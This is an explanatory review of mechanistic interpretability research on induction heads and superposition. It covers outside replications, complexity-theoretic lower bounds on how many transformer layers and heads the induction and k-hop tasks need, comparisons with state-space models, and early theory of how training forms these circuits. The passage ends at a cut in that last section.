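# Induction heads and toy models of superposition: what outside researchers built on Anthropic's early interpretability papers

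## What Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022, and who took it up

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it runs. Between December 2021 and September 2022, the AI company Anthropic published several papers on the subject in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Two ideas from three of those papers spread well beyond the company. One is the induction head, a component of language models that continues repeated patterns in text. The other is superposition, in which a layer stores more pieces of information than it has dimensions.

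Anthropic's researchers wanted to understand the internals of language models because they hoped to make claims about the models' safety. Many of the people who took up the two ideas had other goals. Complexity theorists saw a small, exactly defined problem they could prove theorems about, and physicists and mathematicians saw a network simple enough to solve on paper. It is an open question how many of their findings would still hold if Anthropic's assumptions about neural networks turned out to be wrong, and stating that question precisely requires some technical background.

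### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the usual architecture for such models, each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that is passed through the layers. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. With no layers between the embedding and this matrix, the model could predict only from the current token, for example "Obama" after "Barack".

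An attention head moves information between positions. In "Anna dropped the cup because she", a head might attend from "she" to "Anna" and copy information from "Anna" to "she". If x_i is the residual stream at position i, the head gives each position j ≤ i the score x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. The head then adds the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j to the stream at i. The four W's are learned matrices. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on the fact that these matrices act only in pairs. The product W_Q^T W_K, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there.

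The split between the QK and OV circuits causes errors. Suppose a single head has learned to promote "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word attended. So the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind throughout the weights of their one-layer models.

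The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds a vector scaled by the result back to the stream. Miller and Neo later identified a neuron in GPT-2, a public model from OpenAI, associated with predicting the word "an", but neurons with such a clear role are rare. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and each typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

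### Two heads that continue a pattern

The December 2021 paper covers transformers with no MLPs and at most two attention layers. Once the attention weights are fixed, the rest of the computation is linear. Elhage and colleagues could therefore expand the network into a sum, with one term for each path from an input token to the logits, and study each term separately. They found that a one-layer model amounts to a table of two-token statistics plus many patterns like "keep … in mind". Most of its heads copy, meaning that they raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this, by a measure based on eigenvalues.

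With a second layer, an attention head can use the output of a head in the first layer. The small two-layer models used this mostly for a circuit that Elhage and colleagues named the induction head. If B followed A earlier in the text, the induction head predicts B when A appears again.

After the string "blue fox hid near blue", an induction head should predict "fox". This prediction requires two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, and writes the previous token into a separate part of the current position's residual stream.

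| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Does the note match the current token, "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no |
| 2 | fox | after "blue" | yes |
| 3 | hid | after "fox" | no |
| 4 | near | after "hid" | no |
| 5 | blue | after "near" | no |

The induction head proper sits in the second layer. At position 5 its QK circuit compares the current token with the notes, finds the match at position 2 and attends there. Its OV circuit ignores the note and copies the token itself, "fox", into the prediction. A head in the first layer has no notes to search. It could find the earlier "blue", but all it could copy from there is "blue". (Whether a one-layer transformer could manage the task by some costlier route is a question that complexity theorists later took up.)

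The paper's most demanding test used a block of random tokens repeated three times, so the ordinary statistics of English were no help. The heads still attended to the right places. When a token has no earlier copy, an induction head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

Induction heads can be wired in more than one way. Chris Olah, who led the project, later reported that a software bug had introduced errors into the diagram of which heads feed into which. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens. GPT-2 seems to use a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy.

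Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence, where it attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit. In-context learning is the improvement in prediction that comes from the text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. It is commonly measured by accuracy on a task after a few worked examples, but Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 500th token of a text and the 50th. They went much further than the first paper and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in both small and large models, if one includes heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

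"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short stretch early in training, and in-context learning rose sharply at the same time. This is one of the paper's six arguments that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning. The paper rates its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as "medium, correlational" for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because the researchers switched off individual heads only in the small ones.

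### More features than dimensions

Both papers left MLP layers largely unexplained. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness of the 2021 work. Most neurons they looked at in language models were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. They already suspected superposition because, by their calculation, the neurons that have written to the residual stream halfway through a 50-layer transformer outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

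A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any of them. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and the vectors add when several features are present. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a layer that represents more than m features must use some directions that are not at right angles. This is called superposition. It causes interference, in which one active feature disturbs the reading of others whose directions overlap with its own. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together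 and interference stays low.

In the smallest case, two features share one number. For example, "French" could add 1 to it and "Python code" could subtract 1. Applying a ReLU to the number then recovers "French", and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers "Python code". Both readings are correct unless the input contains both features, in which case their contributions cancel and both readings are zero.

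Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data so that they knew what the features were. When features were frequent, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest, but when features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, in directions that were not all perpendicular. A network with 40 neurons, trained to output the absolute values of 100 rare inputs, also represented more inputs than it had neurons, which suggested that a layer can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. The researchers conjectured from this that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones, though they wrote that it was "very unclear" how far the toy results carry over.

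"Toy Models of Superposition" also credits earlier work. The earliest version of the idea in artificial neural networks that its team knew of was a proposal by Arora and colleagues that the embedding vector for a word with several senses, such as "bank", may be a sum of vectors for the separate senses. It also cites Cheung and colleagues, who had stored several entire models in one set of weights to try to stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones.

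A third precursor is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero vector from a few measurements. If at most k of the vector's n entries are non-zero, recovery needs at least on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. Elhage and colleagues used this result to derive an upper limit on superposition. At a fixed level of sparsity, k grows in proportion to n, so the number of features a layer can hold grows only linearly with its dimensions, although the constant rises steeply as features get rarer. Their toy network is less powerful than a compressed sensing algorithm, which can use any computation to recover the vector, because it has only one matrix and one ReLU.

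Neuroscientists have long studied population codes, in which many neurons jointly represent a stimulus. The paper uses an example of four shapes in four colours to separate two meanings of "distributed" in this context. Four shape neurons and four colour neurons can describe all sixteen combinations by splitting them into independent parts. Four on-off neurons can also label sixteen items, since 2^4 = 16, but only if one item appears at a time. The second scheme resembles superposition. Elhage and colleagues said their contribution was to demonstrate superposition in a trained network where it is known to occur, whereas earlier writers had offered it as an interpretation. They thanked two readers, Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan, for pointing out related work that the team had missed.

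### How the papers reached outsiders

The papers appeared as web pages that ended with a "Comments & Replications" section. Anthropic invited outside researchers to contribute to it, and for the superposition paper it invited people who had already discussed early results with the team. The contributors to the section predicted fairly well who would later work on the subject.

| Contributor | Affiliation given | What they reported |
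|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan | Redwood Research | Reproduced the main plots; found that the boundary between superposition and none moves with the choice of activation function |
| Tom McGrath | DeepMind | Reproduced the basic experiments; solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found a solution that the paper lacks |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Reproduced plots from three parts of the paper |
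| Spencer Becker-Kahn | Future of Humanity Institute | Reproduced some key graphs in very small models |
| Marius Hobbhahn | University of Tübingen | Reproduced two sections and most of a follow-up paper on memorisation |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer | Independent; MIRI; Anthropic | Trained toy models in which each neuron has one meaning |
| Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Beren Millidge | Conjecture | Recovered known features from synthetic data with a sparse autoencoder; got inconclusive results on a small language model |
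| Fred Zhang | UC Berkeley | Explained a regularity in the paper through leverage scores, a tool from numerical linear algebra |

Anthropic published notebooks that redraw the paper's core diagrams and its theoretical phase diagrams. The replicators instead wrote their own code from a draft of the paper, so a bug is unlikely to explain the results. The replications all used small networks and artificial data, so they could not show that a language model behaves the same way. The additions by Sachan, McGrath and Zhang are more valuable than the agreement, because the original team learned something new from each.

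The comments on the induction paper dealt with language models from the start. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, then replaced the learned attention with an idealised version and measured how much of each head's benefit remained. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the previous-token head's benefit. The textbook rule recovered about 65 per cent of the induction head's benefit, and a rule that matches the last two tokens added 10 points, leaving roughly a quarter unexplained. Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly in the middle and later layers.

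Lieberum had to use public models because Anthropic did not release the weights of its own. Anthropic did publish the sizes and training details of its six full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. It also released PySvelte, its software for interactive diagrams, but only described Garcon, the tool its team used to probe large models. Anyone could still easily confirm that induction heads exist by looking at public models. The claim that they arise together with in-context learning was harder to test at scale, because that requires snapshots of a model from throughout its training. EleutherAI's Pythia models, released with such snapshots in 2023, made this much easier. The networks in the superposition paper were small enough for anyone to train on a laptop, which probably helps explain why mathematicians took up the work.

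"Toy Models of Superposition" also left open questions for outside researchers: whether the toy model has a closed-form solution, how many features to expect in superposition, whether superposition would fade in bigger networks, what kinds of calculation a network can perform on features in superposition, and what changes if the features are not independent.

Neel Nanda used this sort of list to recruit new researchers. He had worked at Anthropic and was an author of the 2021 paper and the induction paper, but he appears under the superposition paper as an external researcher. At the end of 2022 he began *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for people new to the field, which he described as "full of low-hanging fruit". He graded the problems from A, which a beginner might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, an ambitious idea that still needs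 planning. One post covers polysemanticity and superposition. One of its problems is to find out whether GPT-2 gives information about word position its own dimensions, free of interference, as the toy model predicts for anything so important, a prediction that could fail. Many of the other problems involve finding more examples of circuits and interpretable neurons.

People working on the list's problems could use a spreadsheet to find collaborators, a chat server, and TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for inspecting GPT-style models. Nanda promoted the list in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he introduced as partly an advertisement. A course page at Calvin University sends students to the list and to a Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon. In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended the list as a source of problems, mainly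 because it left out sparse autoencoders.

Teaching spread the vocabulary as well as the problems. A course by Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, assigns the 2021 paper and credits it with introducing the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits. In the paper itself, however, Elhage and colleagues traced the residual stream to earlier work from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group and noted that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths. They saw their own contribution as putting such observations to use.

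The field was small, and researchers outside Anthropic were often in close contact with those inside it. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarised discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and DeepMind, with comments from Olah and Nanda. Martin Wattenberg worked on the superposition paper from Harvard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the earlier lists, had 29 authors, including Nanda and Wattenberg as well as McGrath and Wu, who had replicated the toy models. The theorists who arrived later came from departments with no stake in the programme, so their assessments are more reliable in that respect.

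### Telling a result from an elaboration

Citations are a poor measure of what such a research programme has produced, because papers that share a vocabulary cite one another whatever they find. A follow-up is productive if it proved or measured something that holds without the concepts of circuits or superposition, made a prediction that could have failed, corrected the original, or was used by people with other aims. Lindner and colleagues, for example, drew on superposition in a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights. A follow-up that only adds cases and leaves every assumption unchanged is an elaboration. Such work can be competent and even necessary, but it gives no new reason to believe the assumptions.

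Wattenberg and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear one, which seemed to count against the linear representation hypothesis. Olah argued that the model might still represent the board linearly, but with different features. Nanda then found that the model linearly represents each square as "mine" or "the opponent's", whereas the experimenters had looked for black or white. Nanda considers this a risky prediction that came true. But Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The hypothesis can therefore survive many failed experiments, and the Othello result supports it mainly because Olah proposed his explanation before anyone had tested it.

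## How many layers the induction heads task needs

The usual circuit for an induction head needs two attention layers, but a one-layer transformer might still reach the right answer another way. Complexity theorists settled whether this is possible, and they did so without assuming anything about features or circuits. They defined the induction head's task as a problem with an exact answer and asked how large a transformer must be to solve it on every input.

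### The task and its k-hop version

The input is a sequence of n tokens from a finite alphabet. At every position, the network must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank (⊥) if the current token has not appeared before. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) writes the output at position i as τ_i = σ_{j+1}, where σ is the input and j is the largest position before i with σ_j = σ_i. This task is stricter than the behaviour Olsson and colleagues looked for in language models, where a head only had to raise the right token's logit.

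Earlier the same year, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had defined a harder version, the k-hop induction heads task. The network jumps to the token after the latest earlier occurrence of the current one, then starts again from where it landed, k times in all. Here are the right outputs for the string b c a b a:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
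|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | c | a | b | a |
| One hop | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | c | b |
| Two hops | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | c |

The last a matches an earlier a at position 3, which is followed by b, so one hop gives b. That b, at position 4, matches an earlier b at position 1, which is followed by c, so two hops give c. A third hop would fail because there is no earlier c.

In 2023, Bietti and colleagues published an explicit two-layer transformer for the one-hop task, with one head in each layer. Like the circuit in Elhage and colleagues' models, it has a previous-token head followed by an induction head. If there are several matches, the second head must also select the latest one. This requires position information, and a position in a text of n tokens takes about log n bits to store. If the alphabet has at most n symbols, the network needs only a constant number of heads, a constant width and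 a precision that grows with log n.

### Why one layer is too small

Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the induction heads task only if hmp grows at least in proportion to n, written hmp = Ω(n). Here h is the number of attention heads, m is the width of the vectors they work with, and p is the number of bits of precision. An alphabet of three symbols is enough for the proof.

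The proof comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input. In the problem called INDEX, Alice holds a string of k bits and Bob holds a number between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the bit at his position in her string. Her message must be at least k bits long. There are 2^k possible strings, so if it were shorter, she would have to send the same message for two different strings, and Bob would give a wrong answer for one of them at any position where they differ.

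Suppose a small one-layer transformer solves the induction heads task. Alice and Bob can use it to cheat. They interleave their inputs into one sequence of n = 2k + 1 tokens, with Alice's bits in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end of the sequence. If Alice holds 101 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The correct output at the last question mark is the token that followed the first one, which is 0, Alice's second bit.

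Bob therefore needs only the transformer's last output. Each head's part of that output is a weighted average over all positions, a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums with one term per token. Each term depends only on one token and the final question mark, which both players know, so Alice and Bob can each add up the terms for their own tokens. For each head, Alice sends Bob the weighted average over her tokens (m numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number). With each number rounded to a few times p bits, her message takes at most C·m·p bits per head for some constant C, or C·h·m·p bits for all h heads. Bob combines her numbers with his to get the answer. Since no message shorter than k bits can work, C·h·m·p must be at least k = (n − 1)/2.

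This argument doesn't extend to two layers. The first layer mixes information from Bob's tokens into the vectors at Alice's positions, so Alice can no longer compute her share of the second layer's sum alone. The previous-token head does this kind of mixing.

The bound applies to the product of the number of heads, the width and the precision, and does not include the size of the MLPs. The proof allows any function to act on a single position, so a larger MLP cannot make up for a narrow attention layer. Enough width would make one layer sufficient. Sanford and colleagues point out that a layer whose vectors have n dimensions, where n is the input length, could gather the entire input into one vector and leave the rest to an MLP. A one-layer transformer can therefore solve the task, but its size must grow in proportion to n, while a two-layer transformer's size only needs to grow with log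 n.

The theorem doesn't depend on whether language models form induction heads. It is also useful beyond the original task. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reduces INDEX to finding a node's only outgoing edge in a graph, and shows that a one-layer transformer needs size proportional to the number of edges.

The number of layers needed depends on how the input is split into tokens. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) represented each edge of a graph as a single token. One transformer layer with a width of order log N, where N is the size of the graph, can then tell whether a given edge exists. In the induction heads task, by contrast, the token to match and the token to copy are at different positions, so a network must combine them before it can do the lookup.

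### How depth grows with the number of hops

Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (log₂ k rounded down, plus two) can do the k-hop task with one head per layer and constant width. It doesn't need a layer for every hop because each layer after the second can double the number of hops. After two layers, each position can store where its own first hop lands. In the third layer, it attends to that position and retrieves where that position's hop lands, which gives it two hops. A fourth layer brings the total to four hops, and a fifth to eight.

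They also trained transformers with two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters, on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Each model had to handle every k from 0 to 16. Four layers were enough for about four hops, five for eight and six for sixteen, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns of the trained models also matched intermediate results of the construction, such as the position reached after a certain number of hops. The experiment could easily have failed, because training does not always find a solution that a network can represent.

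The proof that fewer layers are not enough depends on an unproven conjecture about Massively Parallel Computation, a model of computer clusters in which many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, exchange messages in rounds. Researchers in distributed computing widely believe that such a cluster needs on the order of log N rounds to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. Sanford and colleagues showed that a cluster can simulate a transformer in a constant number of rounds per layer, using one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens, and others to pass vectors between them. If the conjecture is true, a transformer doing k hops needs a depth of order log k, as long as its width times its number of heads stays well below k, and k grows like some power of the sequence length, up to the square root.

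Theorists have since proved lower bounds that don't rely on an unproven conjecture, for transformers of any fixed depth and for related tasks. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) describes the method, which Chen and colleagues introduced. It models an L-layer transformer as L + 2 players who exchange messages of limited size in L stages. If the players cannot solve a repeated-lookup problem with messages of that size, neither can an L-layer transformer of the corresponding width.

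### Function composition

Around the same time, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studied a close relative of the two-hop task. A prompt lists facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", then asks for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the network has to compose two functions, one from people to mothers and one from people to professions. A single attention layer with H heads cannot always succeed when H(d + 1)p is less than n log n, where n is the number of possible inputs to each function, d is the size of a head's output, and p is again the precision in bits.

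Their proof has three players. Faye knows the second function, Grace knows the first, and Xavier knows whom the question is about. Faye and Grace may talk to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye does not know that Xavier needs her function's value for Helen, so she has to describe the whole function. That takes n log n bits, because there are n^n possible functions. Each head's weighted average again splits into one part for each player, and Faye's part is d + 1 numbers.

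The result also gives a lower bound on the average error. If the layer falls R bits short of the n log n needed, it gives the wrong answer with probability at least R/(3n log n), averaged over all functions and questions. A layer that can pass on only half of the bits needed is therefore wrong at least one time in six. The one-layer bound for induction heads has no average-case version, and shows only that a layer that is too small will give the wrong answer on some input.

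Peng and colleagues present their theorem as a root cause of hallucination in language models, which is a much bigger claim because language models have many layers. They suspect that the weakness extends to these models, and support this with examples of chatbots failing at composition. But the k-hop construction handles two hops in three layers at constant width, so there is little reason to expect a deep model to lack the capacity for a single composition. Their separate argument about long chains of operations covers any number of layers, but it depends on an unproved assumption from complexity theory.

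### Heads that width cannot replace

All of these one-layer bounds include width or precision in the product, so they don't rule out that one very wide and very precise head could replace many heads. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, September 2026) proved that one attention-only layer with k heads cannot do k + 1 hops, whatever its width and precision.

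The simplest case is one head and two hops. Two bits, x and y, can be encoded in the string `a x b (1 − x) ? z ?`, where z is `a` if y is 0 and `b` if y is 1. If both bits are 1, the string is `a 1 b 0 ? b ?`. The first hop from the final question mark leads to `b`, and the second leads to the token after the earlier `b`, which is 0. In general, the second hop gives 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree, which is the exclusive or of x and y.

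A layer with a single head cannot compute whether two bits are equal, whatever its width or precision. The layer's output, 0 or 1, depends on which of the two logits is larger. The difference between the logits is a fraction with a positive denominator, so its sign depends only on the numerator. The numerator is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one of the two bits, so its values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as its values at (0,1) and (1,0). For the layer to be right on all four inputs, the first total would have to be zero or more and the second less than zero, which is impossible because they are equal.

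With k heads, multiplying out the denominators gives a sum of products of k factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so each product is independent of at least one of k + 1 bits, and the same cancellation follows. The problem encoded in the hops is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd. The minimum number of heads needed to compute the parity of k bits is exactly k. For hops, a large gap remains between the lower bound and the known one-layer constructions, which need a number of heads exponential in the number of hops.

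The theorem applies to layers without an MLP. For the ordinary one-hop task, it requires only one head, so it does not replace the 2024 bound.

### Matching longer contexts

The textbook induction head matches one token, but real ones seem to make some use of the last two. Theorists usually study what a network needs to match the last k tokens by using Markov chains. In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. If every training sequence comes from a new random chain, a network cannot memorise the probabilities, so the best it can do is find every earlier place where the last k symbols occurred and count what came next (with some smoothing). A head that attends most strongly to exactly those places is a k-th order induction head. Unlike the exact task, this one uses all the matches, not only the latest.

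Experiments by Edelman and colleagues and by Nichani and colleagues had suggested that a two-layer transformer needs about k heads to learn an order-k Markov chain, with one head attending one position back, another two positions back, and so on. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, trained transformers for longer and found that one head per layer was enough for two layers to learn chains up to order 4 and for three layers to learn order 8, the highest they tried.

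They then proved that three layers with one head each can represent the count for any k. Their construction combines the last k symbols into a single vector by adding their one-hot vectors (lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the symbol) with weights 1, 3, 9 and so on. With k = 2, the pair "ab" becomes three quarters a and one quarter b, while "ba" becomes one quarter a and three quarters b. The first layer computes this summary for the k symbols ending at each position, and the second computes it for the k symbols just before that position. The third layer compares the current position's first summary with every earlier position's second summary, using the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 only when all k symbols match.

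To get that cosine, the network has to divide each vector by its length. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the residual stream, can do this. Without layer normalisation or MLPs, Rajaraman and colleagues needed either k heads or about log k layers. They argued that one-head models of this kind cannot use far fewer than log k layers, under an assumption about which attention patterns the model learns.

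A year later, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of layers to two in *What One Cannot, Two Can*. They noticed that the two summaries do not depend on each other, so two heads in the same layer can compute them in parallel. They then found a version that needs only one head per layer.

| Construction for order k | Layers | Heads | MLPs and layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 2 | k in the first layer | no |
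| Rajaraman and colleagues | about log₂ k | 1 per layer | no |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 per layer | yes |
| Ekbote and colleagues | 2 | 2, then 1 | yes |
| Ekbote and colleagues | 2 | 1 per layer | yes |

One layer is too few even for k = 1 unless it is very large, so two is the minimum for a small network. Extra hops require more layers. A longer match doesn't, but in both one-head constructions the number of bits per parameter grows with k, because k symbols have to fit into the digits of one vector.

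### A test for rival architectures

Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Many researchers have looked for designs that need less, and recall tasks are a quick way to see what such a design does worse.

These tasks are older than the induction heads papers. In 2014 Graves, Wayne and Danihelka tested their Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory, on a task they called associative recall. The network received a list of items, then one of those items again, and had to produce the item that had followed it. This is the induction heads task with items in place of tokens. In 2016 Ba and colleagues used a similar test with pairs of letters and digits. Anthropic's papers added evidence that language models learn to do this on their own, which gave designers a better reason to care about scores on these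 tasks.

Many of the designs that need less computation are state-space models, which process a text from left to right and keep a summary of fixed size. In late 2022 Fu, Dao and colleagues designed one called H3 using two synthetic tests, associative recall and a task named after induction heads. Earlier state-space models had done worse than attention on both tests. A year later Gu and Dao reported that their model Mamba, trained on induction sequences of 256 tokens, still gave the right answer on sequences of about a million tokens.

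The million-token result is less impressive if the query is always the same marker, as it was in H3's induction test, because the model can then store just what follows that marker from the start. The sequences in the one-layer proof are just as easy for a recurrent network, which needs to store only the bit after the question mark. The task is harder for a fixed-size summary when any of S symbols may be the query, because the summary must then record which symbol most recently followed each of them, which takes on the order of S log S bits.

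In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this difference matters for real text. They compared attention with gated convolutions, another design that needs less compute, and attributed 82 per cent of the gap in language modelling quality to tokens that repeat a pair of words from earlier in the text. Gated convolutions had passed the earlier synthetic tests, so the paper proposed multi-query associative recall, in which the model has to answer many queries in a single sequence. This test showed the gap too. In 2024 Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the model's size, while a state-space model cannot copy a string that holds more information than its state can hold.

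Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a width of order N/k⁶ to follow k hops, where N is the sequence length. This covers Mamba, which works as a recurrent network when it generates text. They proved similar limits for Performer and Longformer, two forms of attention that need less computation. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps before answering also needs k such steps, unless it is very large.

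The factor k⁶ makes the recurrent bound weak in practice. The bound doesn't apply to a recurrent network with 48 layers for up to 48 hops. At 49 hops, k⁶ is about 14 billion, so the bound requires more than trivial width only for texts longer than about 14 billion tokens, ignoring constants. It shows a qualitative difference between the architectures, but it cannot explain why a particular state-space model does badly on a benchmark. The limits on memory and the results on real text in *Zoology* are better evidence for that.

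Designers have since combined the two approaches, with a few full attention layers among many linear attention layers, which take less compute. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear layers cannot always make up for missing full ones. For a task that chains L functions, L − 1 full layers are too few, even with 2^{3L²} linear layers after each (4,096 for L = 2). The prompts in the proof may be as long as the model's size (heads times width times precision) raised to the power 4·16^L. For L = 2 that is the 1,024th power, which is far longer than any real prompt.

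### What the bounds say about trained language models

All of these results concern worst cases of a clean task, while language models process ordinary text and only have to be right most of the time. Peng and colleagues objected to earlier theory on the same grounds. Hahn had proved in 2020 that transformers cannot recognise parity in inputs of every length, but others then built transformers that do it reliably at any practical length.

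The one-layer bound is open to the same objection. A layer of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits per number, can pass on about 12,000 bits. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, and in a sequence of that length Alice holds only 511 bits. The theorem would exclude such a layer only for texts of tens of thousands of tokens. A larger vocabulary lowers that threshold, because each of Alice's tokens then carries more bits, but it stays above 1,024 tokens. For function composition, the limit would apply from about 1,200 facts per function, and two lists of that length would not fit into GPT-2's context.

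One-layer models still fail in practice at much shorter lengths. Bietti and colleagues found it hard to train them on a version of the induction heads task that two-layer models learned. The theorem probably doesn't explain this failure at the sizes people train. A likelier explanation is that gradient descent does not find the awkward solutions that a wide single layer would allow.

Today's models also have enough layers for the task. By the formula for k hops, 32 layers are enough for more than a billion hops. If a deep language model fails to connect two facts in its prompt, the cause must be what it learned.

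Sanford and colleagues concede that "expressivity does not imply learnability", but reply that their bounds agree with experiments. Their theory predicts that transformers should beat graph neural networks, which pass messages only along a graph's edges, at deciding whether a graph is connected. A transformer with 60 million parameters, trained on 100,000 graphs, was correct 98.0 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent for the best graph network. With only 1,000 training graphs, the transformer scored 92.9 per cent and the best graph network scored 94.0 per cent. These results support the predicted advantage of transformers when there is enough training data, but provide little evidence about how many layers a transformer needs.

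The k-hop experiment is the better reply, because each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops the networks could follow, as predicted, in sequences of just 100 tokens. The lower bound is asymptotic and implies nothing definite at that length, so the theory correctly predicted something about trained networks that it had not proved. But those networks were trained only on the hop task, and a language model trained on text has other ways to use its layers.

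By 2025 the task had become a standard exercise. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a manual for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, includes induction heads and balanced-bracket recognition among its worked examples.

The Markov chain results show why the proofs are useful despite the objection. Experiments had suggested that a two-layer model with one head could not learn chains above first order, but longer training showed that it could. A lower bound applies to every setting of the weights, so more training cannot overturn it. The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but leave open whether gradient descent will find them.

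## How training produces induction heads

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, using a procedure called gradient descent. At each step the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the weights would affect the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Although each step is small, Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form during a short stretch of training within the first few billion tokens. The loss curve, which otherwise falls smoothly, has a visible bump at the same point.

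It is also surprising that gradient descent finds the circuit at all. An induction head searches information written by a previous-token head, and that information is useless until an induction head searches it, so neither head seems to help until the other has formed. Theorists have studied both puzzles in very small networks on artificial data, where they can follow every matrix through training.

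### Weight matrices as lists of pairs

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, generated strings of 256 characters in which most characters follow one another as often as they do in Shakespeare. A few characters in each string are triggers, and within that string the same randomly chosen character follows every occurrence of a given trigger. For example, z might follow every q in one string, and m might follow every q in the next. A model can memorise the ordinary pairs from the training data, but it has to look up the trigger pairs in the string itself. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives "Avada Kedavra", which recurs in texts about Harry Potter, as an example from ordinary text.

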